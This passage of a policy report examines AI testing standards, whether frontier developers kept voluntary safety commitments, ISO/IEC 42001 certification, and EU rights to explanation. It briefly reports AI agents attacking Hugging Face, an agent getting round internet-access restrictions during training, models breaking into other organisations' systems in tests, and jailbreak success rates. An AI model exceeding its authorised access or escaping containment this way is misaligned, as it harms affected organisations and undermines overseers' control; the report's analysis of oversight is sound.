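A measurement standard should therefore also cover containment. Institutes that isolate their agents differently may get different scores, as the task with the missing file shows. A common rule could require testers to copy all necessary files into the sandbox and to confirm before each run that the agent cannot connect to anything outside it. This would make the test safer and the scores easier to compare.

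### Whether one country accepts another's test

The UK and Canada have gone further than most countries in planning to work together. In October 2026 they renewed a partnership on AI safety science that dates from May 2024. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), they will work on compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and evaluation methods. They will also "explore" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. The text mentions recognition of good security practices but does not commit either country to accepting the other's test results.

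No country appears to have agreed to accept another's evaluation of an advanced AI model in place of its own. The network's documents are meant to make results comparable, a precondition for accepting them, but contain no procedure for accepting another country's results. AI testing institutes also have no equivalent of the accreditation that helps companies use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate abroad.

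Governments have reason to be cautious about relying on foreign test results while institutes still differ over scoring and settings. A government that relied on one would need to know that it concerned the same version of the model, and would probably want to see the tasks and logs. Canada's institute thinks evaluators should withhold these materials from the public when the tests concern weapons or hacking. The UK and Canada can share some of them through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Kenya is outside the alliance, and there is no record showing that it could rerun the tests, so it would have to accept the result without checking it.

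A country could also check another country's test results before relying on them. For example, British testers could test a model and send Canada the complete logs, and Canadian reviewers could score a sample of the responses themselves. If their scores matched the British scores, Canada would not have to repeat the whole test, and it could still decide for itself how much risk to accept.

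## Whether leading AI developers follow what they have agreed to

The government institutes' joint exercises test how models behave but don't check whether their developers have kept their promises. Researchers at universities and non-profits have tried to check this, mainly by reading what companies publish. Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, but the frameworks leave the hardest decisions unresolved. Companies have published evidence for only about half of what they promised the White House. Several leading developers have also weakened their pledges to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

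### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that eventually did: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These lists omit two of the 20 signatories, so at least 60 per cent published a framework.

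Some of the 12 companies probably missed the deadline. More than half announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers. At most five therefore had one at the start of the year, a few weeks before the deadline. xAI published only a draft in February and finished its framework in August.

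The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported in its July *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, which a count of published documents would miss.

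### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and most of her colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that the company states the maximum risk it will accept, which could be a number of deaths or a description of a scenario. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". They weighted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

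Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33 per cent. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Low scores are not surprising in a young industry, because the criteria describe what mature industries do. But a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could promise much more than they do.

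The frameworks are strongest on the procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, on which six companies scored 75 per cent. They are much weaker on defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify. Every company scored below 25 per cent on this, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

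A company whose framework states that it "may" pause development keeps its commitment whether or not it pauses. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company with stricter rules can therefore look less reliable.

The grades also do not measure whether the promised procedures are any good or whether anyone follows them. A company could set a threshold for dangerous capabilities far too high and still score well for having one.

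### Whether companies carried out their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* compares promises with conduct most directly. The researchers divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which staff can access a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). They searched for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

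The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, scored highest: OpenAI (83 per cent), Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53 per cent, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 37 per cent, and Apple scored 13.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. The study gives the average for that commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only 17 per cent fits its results for individual companies. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of the companies made no models that produce either and mostly got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

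The researchers gave points for helpful steps even if a company's other conduct contradicted those steps, because the original promise was too vague to support a stricter test. A company could therefore earn a point without having dealt with the problem. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

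The study's main weakness is that a company scored zero if it had published no evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company that protected its model weights but published nothing about it would have received the same score as one that left them unprotected.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions about, for example, training data, energy use, risk tests and how people use the model. Seven companies submitted reports. The researchers compiled the evidence on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources and the effects of their models after release.

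The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became, because the team had replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. Clearer signs of a retreat are that only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14, and that some stopped disclosing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also never agreed to publish much of what the index covers, so it only partly measures whether they keep their promises.

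The Future of Life Institute's index covers more kinds of conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence for 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower protection, incident handling and military use. The evidence came from public sources up to 3 June 2026 and from a questionnaire that five companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the final grades are averages. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

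These grades cover more of what companies do than a count of documents would, but readers cannot trace them to particular promises. The individual experts' grades are confidential. Some indicators have little to do with keeping promises, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence or answered the institute's questionnaire. A company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade because it had promised so little.

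The table compares the four sets of results. In the transparency column, "middle" means one of seven companies that averaged 36 out of 100.

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Content of framework, 2025 | Transparency, 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Middle | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Middle | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | Middle | C |
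| Meta | 67% | 21% | Middle | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Declined to take part | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Middle | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Declined to take part | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Declined to take part | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 14 out of 100 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | None published | Did not respond | D- |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | None published | Middle | D- |
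| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None published | Middle | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | Bottom three | F |

### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

The G7's Hiroshima process has a code of 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI. Companies can choose to describe how they carry out the code in a questionnaire run by the OECD, but they did not sign the code as they signed the Seoul text. The first version of the questionnaire, from 2025, covered identifying and managing risks, information security, transparency, governance, incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

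The OECD analysed the answers of 20 organisations. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, most combined measurements with expert judgement when they assessed risks, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described worked in practice. For example, a company might report that it filters requests for help with weapons, but not how many dangerous requests get past the filter.

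That missing figure matters because controls often fail. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers using specially written inputs get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. A company can therefore keep its promises and still release a model that people can misuse.

The G7 has since revised the questionnaire. In a declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers praised the new version and reported that many more companies were taking part. They did not mention whether companies must now show that their controls work. The ministers also planned talks with the OECD and members of NAAIMES on making companies' risk assessments easier to compare. More reports will help researchers see what companies claim to do, but researchers won't know whether the claims are true unless someone checks them.

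### Promises that companies changed or dropped

Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like. Stelling and colleagues compared versions from two companies and found that both had become weaker in places. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the August version, it dropped the promise of outside tests, wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement, and removed specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. It did so without publishing the usual document describing its tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results.

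Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder for an outsider to check.

Either company may have had good reasons. It may have chosen its original thresholds badly, or its staff may have improved internal procedures while simplifying the public text. But neither published a clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies learned something or just wanted more freedom.

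In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and explained the change. It removed its promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The previous version already contained part of this reasoning. Anthropic argued that if competitors went ahead without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little to the overall risk, and said it might then lower its requirements. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage when others continue with weaker safeguards. The argument is reasonable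 for a single company, because the public would gain little from a pause by Anthropic if a less careful competitor released an equally dangerous model a month later.

Measuring a model's risk against competitors' models works badly when every company does it. Suppose a developer releases a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks. A second developer has a similar model and concludes that releasing it adds little risk, since attackers can already use the first. A third reasons the same way about the first two. The second and third decisions are both consistent with a framework that measures risk this way, even if neither company would have accepted the danger had it been first. Google DeepMind's framework now allows the company to take this kind of comparison into account, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

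Anthropic's change is also hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk exceeds the company's threshold. Anthropic could argue that it may define that threshold by comparison with other companies, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether that is allowed.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

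Governments have begun to set penalties for developers that violate their own frameworks. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, though it is unclear what counts as one. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones unless the law sets a minimum for what a framework must contain.

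### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can stop work without a legal order. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it put a two-week pause on the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it classified a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework.

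Although Astra reached that level, OpenAI began releasing it two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking capabilities.

Later that month, an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. In response, OpenAI announced a pause in all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

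These delays must have set OpenAI back against its competitors, so its safety rules are more than publicity. The shelved release is the strongest example, because internal tests led OpenAI to hold back a model before customers could use it. The training pauses are weaker evidence for thresholds, since they followed incidents. OpenAI itself also decided when it was safe to resume. Its framework gives the final decision to its leaders, who may accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. They could have made the opposite choice in September without violating the framework.

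The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence before any of this happened, so OpenAI's C grade does not reflect it. The grade also does not reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

### What published documents can prove

None of the studies used companies' internal records, such as test logs or minutes of meetings where managers approved a release. The researchers had to infer conduct from documents and questionnaires, so they could have overestimated or underestimated how well companies kept their commitments.

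Secrecy can make a company look worse than it is. If ten of the 16 White House signatories limited access to their model weights but only three wrote about it publicly, the score for that question would be 19 per cent, when the true figure would be 63 per cent. The error is probably largest for security, because describing defences in detail may help thieves. But secrecy cannot excuse every low score, because at least one company published something on each of the security questions, and others could probably do the same.

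After Wan and colleagues sent companies their first scores for the transparency index, the companies clarified or corrected their answers, and the average score rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19. These gains reflect a real improvement in disclosure, but they would be misleading as a measure of conduct because the companies had mostly improved their descriptions of what they did.

Companies with less capable models may also find it easier to promise strict measures against catastrophic risks, because their models are unlikely to trigger them. This is one possible reason why Stelling and colleagues found that the best score on 16 of their 65 criteria came from outside the five leading developers.

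The ranking of companies even depends on which documents are assessed. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's for content because it described possible catastrophes in more detail and used fewer vague phrases. The Future of Life Institute, which considered a wider range of evidence, ranked Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Both results can be right, but neither is enough for a government to determine which company is safer.

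None of these studies separates the effect of a pledge from what the company would have done anyway. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, while those that signed in September scored 45 per cent. The first group had barely two months longer to act, so the researchers suspect that its practices were already closer to the commitments when it signed. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice are also slightly more transparent than other companies, but this may be because companies that are comfortable with disclosure are more willing to sign.

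The publication of safety frameworks is the strongest evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. Most of the 12 companies announced theirs in the year of the Seoul deadline, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had published none. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar policies in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and EU and Californian lawmakers were preparing their own requirements by 2025. The deadline probably led some companies to write a framework sooner, but it may not have made them test their models more carefully.

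Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 makes the effect of pause pledges look especially uncertain. The company had dropped its pledge six months earlier, but it still stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused at about the same time. Models from both companies had just broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which may explain the pauses better than anything in the companies' frameworks.

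Researchers could learn more if companies recorded what they were already doing when they signed a pledge. The White House study recommends that each company publish a report after six months, listing its actions on each commitment and identifying those it would not have taken otherwise. An outsider with access to records from before and after the pledge could then check which actions were new.

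## Whether other companies and national governments take up the standards

Frontier developers publish frameworks and test results that researchers can compare with the developers' promises. A bank or clinic that uses AI rarely publishes anything similar, so a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, is often the only public sign that it follows a shared AI standard. Accredited certificates have existed only since late 2024, and some cover only part of what a company does with AI. Many governments have adopted standards of their own, but far fewer have the incident reporting that would help show whether those standards work.

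### When accredited certification began

Anyone can audit a company against a published standard and issue a certificate, so careful customers look for one from an accredited certifier.

The US accreditation board, ANAB, opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, a month after the standard was published, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. In autumn 2024, Schellman, a compliance firm in Florida, announced that it was the first certifier ANAB had accredited for the standard, as reported in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2024). A competitor, A-LIGN (2024), announced its own accreditation three weeks later and said it had already taken customers through to certification. Some early certificates therefore came from firms that were not yet accredited to issue them.

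Other countries were slower. Canada tried out the procedure with only three organisations (the accountancy firm EY, the RAI Institute and the bank ATB Financial), according to SCC's *AI Accreditation Pilot Lessons Learned Report* (2024). The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, ran a larger pilot in 2025, with its assessors observing certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. That September, seven certifiers were close to finishing and 12 more had applied. In November, BSI, which already had Dutch accreditation, became the first to gain UKAS accreditation (BSI, 2025). The joint accreditation system of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers by September 2026, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

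Adding these figures together would overstate the number of certifiers, because the same firms apply in several countries; Schellman, for instance, was also in the British pilot. For most of the standard's first two years, British companies could not get a UKAS-backed certificate, so a low number of certificates from that period is weak evidence that companies were uninterested. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, describes the evidence on adoption as thin for this reason.

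Accreditation also addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a certifier audits its own work, such as a risk process it designed for a client. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to sell their ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. India's accreditation board, NABCB, includes this rule in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which it uses to examine certifiers.

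### What the certificates cover

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The think tank CEPA calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark", but notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification only for parts of their AI operations.

A certificate can cover quite a small part of a company's business. When AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, it listed four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The list did not include Rekognition, a face recognition service that AWS also sold. A police force that bought Rekognition because "AWS is certified" would have misunderstood what the certificate covered, although AWS had said nothing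 false.

Smaller companies face the same choice of scope. The Danish software company Auditdata (2026) has a certificate that covers its use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, as well as in consulting and internal work. Under its terms, the company may not use the certificate to label products, processes or services. The certificate also refers to a Statement of Applicability, which records which of the standard's controls the company applies. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard, so a customer should ask for the statement too, to see which ones apply.

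Government bodies can also be certified. Saudi Arabia's standards organisation obtained a certificate in 2026 and uses AI in its laboratories to help validate data, according to a press release from BSI, which sold it the audit.

A regulator or court can draw only a modest conclusion from such a certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a certified company whose AI agent can act by itself. Because the standard requires a risk assessment, the company must at least have written down that the agent can do this, so it can't easily claim in an investigation that it never considered the matter. But the certificate doesn't show that the company limited the agent's actions sensibly.

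*CEDAR-42001* (2026) distinguishes meeting a requirement from meeting it well. It breaks the standard into 159 questions and assesses first whether a company conforms on each one, then how mature the practice behind the answer is. In a trial on an invented company called Meridian, 143 items (89.9 per cent) conformed, but only 49 of those (34.3 per cent) reached the highest category of assurance. The trial shows that a company could pass nearly every item while having strong evidence for less than a third of all the items. The percentages don't measure how real companies perform, because Meridian is invented and one analyst wrote all the questions.

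### What surveys can and cannot show

Certificate counts leave out the many companies that use a standard without paying for an audit, and everyone who uses NIST's risk framework, which has no official certificate. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports from a 2026 standards summit that US organisations rely on NIST's documents to cope with differing state laws, while some European ones complain that they cannot comply with the AI Act without the standards they were promised. These are impressions from a conference, where people who care about standards are heavily overrepresented.

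A large survey of standards users has the same problem. IFAN, an international federation of organisations that use standards, received a record 861 responses to its 2025 survey. According to CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*, respondents adopt standards mainly for quality and safety, and justify day-to-day use by regulation and suppliers' requirements. Small and medium-sized firms and European organisations dominate the sample. The survey covers standards of every kind, so it can suggest why a company might take up an AI standard. It can't show what share of companies have done so, because a company that ignores standards has little reason to answer.

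Surveys by firms that sell certification or compliance software are even less reliable for measuring adoption. Their respondents are often customers or people who downloaded a guide to the standard, and the seller benefits if readers think everyone else is already certified.

To measure take-up, a statistics office could draw a random sample from a national business register and first ask which companies use AI. To distinguish companies that carry out a standard from those that only endorse it, the office could then ask about recent events, such as whether anyone had changed or stopped an AI project in the past year because of a risk assessment, and whether an outsider had examined the records. It should avoid asking whether companies "follow" NIST or ISO, since a manager who has skimmed the NIST framework can honestly say yes.

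### Three routes from a standard to an obligation

A government can adopt an international text as a national standard, refer to it in a law, or demand it from suppliers.

National adoption is the easiest form of uptake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that India's standards bureau has adopted both ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894. Japan issued the rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, as a national standard on 20 August 2026, 13 months after the international version (JSA, *JIS Q 42006*, 2026). In July, Germany had only a draft of the same text, published by DIN (2026). Adoption doesn't oblige anyone to follow a standard, but it gives companies a text in their own language, or at least one with national standing, that regulators and buyers can cite.

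Texas took the second route with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The Act bans certain uses of AI, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm. It doesn't require companies to follow NIST, but a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. This defence resembles the EU's presumption of conformity but is looser, because courts must decide what counts as substantial compliance with a document that NIST wrote as advice.

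Public purchasing can be stricter. Since 2014, the UK government has required suppliers to hold a computer security certificate called Cyber Essentials for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. A supplier without one cannot win those contracts, even if no law requires it to be certified. A health service could likewise accept AI bids only from certified companies, and it could avoid the problem of narrow scopes by requiring that the certificate cover the product it is buying. The disadvantage is the cost to small vendors, which CEPA expects to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, while large companies can afford a second or third certificate. If hospitals required certificates that only large suppliers could afford, they might have fewer products to choose from and no better evidence about any of them.

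### An assessment of 24 countries

The most detailed recent comparison of governments is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. It covers 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. For each country, researchers looked for evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions and used the answers to grade 22 areas of governance from S, the best, down to D. The assessment treats an S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". It doesn't combine the grades into a national score or ranking.

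Sixteen countries had such arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only six had them for reporting AI incidents, and seven for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. The grades have different requirements, so these counts don't show that governments are good at standards and bad at incidents.

| Area | Countries graded S or A | What an A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | 16 of 24 | A national AI standard, participating membership of ISO/IEC's AI committee, and one of: a certification or testing scheme, a standard issued or reviewed since 2024, or a published plan |
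| Reporting incidents | 6 of 24 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling a specific incident since 2024 |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | 7 of 24 | An international exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and either an information-sharing agreement or a joint notice |

A government can get an A for standards by joining the ISO/IEC committee, adopting an international standard word for word and publishing a plan for further standards, even if no company in the country has used the standard. For an A on incidents, it must also show that officials have dealt with a real case. A country with a reporting channel and a legal duty but no published case gets a B. If the assessment had also required evidence of use for an A on standards, the figure of 16 would probably have been lower.

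It comes closest to measuring use in another area, independent verification, where more than 40 per cent of the countries received an S or A. One of the questions there is whether any domestic organisation has a certificate for its AI management or an AI product. One certified organisation is enough for a yes, so the answer is the same for a country with one certificate as for a country with a thousand.

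The researchers relied on public documents, mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists, up to 31 August 2026. "No" means that they found no evidence in the sources they listed, so a government that handles incidents confidentially, perhaps through its intelligence services, could get a lower grade than it deserves. This probably affects incident reporting and cross-border warnings more than standards, which governments normally publish. The choice of countries may raise the totals. The researchers considered the availability of public information when choosing countries, and governments that have done little about AI have little to publish, so they were less likely to be included. The sample has only three lower-income countries: Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

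The World Internet Conference is based in China, and China's premier, Li Qiang, opened its summit on 3 November, according to *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026), an article in a state newspaper. The writing group came from the conference and Chinese research institutions. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, but also BSI and SaferAI, the organisation that graded developers' safety frameworks.

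China is one of the countries assessed, and some questions suit its way of regulating, such as whether developers must register their algorithms with the state. Others suit the EU or the United States, such as whether government bodies publish a register of the AI they use. Readers can check for bias to some extent because the assessment publishes the rules for every grade. Bias would also affect the totals less than it would affect China's own grades. If China's grade on standards were too generous, the correct total would be 15 instead of 16.

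### Whether certification changes outcomes

Even perfect figures on take-up would not show whether certified companies cause less harm. Comparing them with uncertified companies could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to get certified. Suppose certification has no effect on AI incidents, and that 100 careful companies each have two incidents a year while 100 careless ones each have six. Sixty of the careful companies get certified, because it takes them little extra work, but only ten of the careless ones do. The certified companies then average 2.6 incidents a year and the uncertified ones 4.8, a 46 per cent difference that certification did not cause.

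Studies of AI certification are only beginning. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites two studies that report benefits from ISO/IEC 42001 in logistics and clinical settings, including greater resilience, a better reputation and more trust from customers. A hospital may well value these benefits, but a better reputation and more trust don't show whether its software now makes fewer mistakes, which its patients would want to know.

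Older management-system standards have a longer record, and the best known is ISO 9001, on quality. Levine and Toffel, in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and matched adopters of the standard with similar companies that had not adopted it. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales, workforces and wages grew faster. Injury rates among their workers fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching removes some of the bias in the example above, though it can't account for differences the researchers couldn't observe, such as better managers. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so injuries are a harsher test of it than business performance, but an AI certificate faces a similar test when customers treat it as evidence about harm.

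The results for ISO 14001, on environmental management, are more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) examined about 3,700 US industrial facilities and found that joining the standard improved their compliance with environmental law. ISO 14001 is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001, since both deal with harm to outsiders and let organisations set many of their own targets. The effect is plausible because a factory preparing for a yearly audit may notice a leaking tank before an inspector does.

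But those facilities were subject to detailed pollution laws, and government inspectors visited them whether or not they had a certificate. The laws set limits that the standard left open, and the inspectors' records gave researchers a measure of success independent of the companies and their auditors. Most companies that use AI are not subject to comparably detailed laws or government inspections. White reports that Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, told the 2026 summit that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not how to measure it.

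Because certifiers gained accreditation earlier in some countries than in others, researchers could compare companies in the early countries with similar companies elsewhere that had to wait. This would reduce the problem of careful companies certifying first. The researchers would still need a count of AI incidents at both groups of companies. If they relied on voluntary reports, certified companies might look worse because following the standard had led them to keep records. A legal duty to report would produce better figures, but only six of the 24 governments have one that they can show to be working.

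## What laws and standards require AI systems to explain

What an organisation must explain about its AI systems depends on the situation and on who is asking, and no country appears to require an explanation of every AI output. A bank can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without telling a rejected applicant why its software rejected her. Her right to an explanation has to come from data protection, credit or AI law. The EU has one of the widest ranges of explanation duties, including several under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

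| Who receives it | Trigger | What they receive | Main exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person (GDPR, Article 15) | A significant decision made solely by automated means | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case | Complaint to a data protection authority, court action, compensation |
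| Affected person (AI Act, Article 86) | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure; cases where other EU law gives the same right | Complaint to a national regulator; penalties set by each country |
| Business using the system (AI Act, Article 13) | Supply of a high-risk system | Instructions covering limits, accuracy and how to interpret the output | Most systems already on the market when the duty starts | Fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover |
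| Regulator (GDPR, Article 58) | An investigation | All the information it needs for its work | None for trade secrets, which its staff must keep confidential | Orders and fines |
| Public (AI Act, Article 50) | A chatbot, a deepfake or certain AI-generated text | Notice that AI is involved, but no reasons | Obvious cases and some police uses | Fines, as under Article 13 |

### The EU right to an explanation

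Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of a person's own case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that sceptics pointed out that the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding introduction. Others replied that nobody could use the GDPR's rights together without such an explanation.

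The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the question in February 2025, when it recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated process worked and of its result. In the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

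The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", briefly and in terms the person can understand. A complex formula or a list of every step does not meet this duty. The Court suggested that a credit agency could instead say how far different data about the person would have changed the result. If the Austrian court confirmed that the agency's actual assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, the agency also had to explain why.

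An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. With these she could have checked the agency's account. A short explanation is easier to understand, but she has little to compare it with, so she may need a regulator or court to check it for her.

The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a national court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge could, for instance, let an applicant learn that card debt counted most but withhold the exact weights. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

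The ruling covers only decisions made solely by automated means. A recruiter who reads an AI ranking and then chooses the candidates herself may fall outside it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court narrowed this gap by treating a score as a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars still doubt that the right is effective, partly because many automated decisions remain outside the rules.

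Article 86 of the AI Act should help in the recruiter's case, because it also covers decisions that a human makes based on a high-risk system's output. Its starting date is confusing. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* lists the article in the Act's chapter on supervision and remedies, which has applied in general since 2 August 2026. But the final text of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit and the other listed uses.

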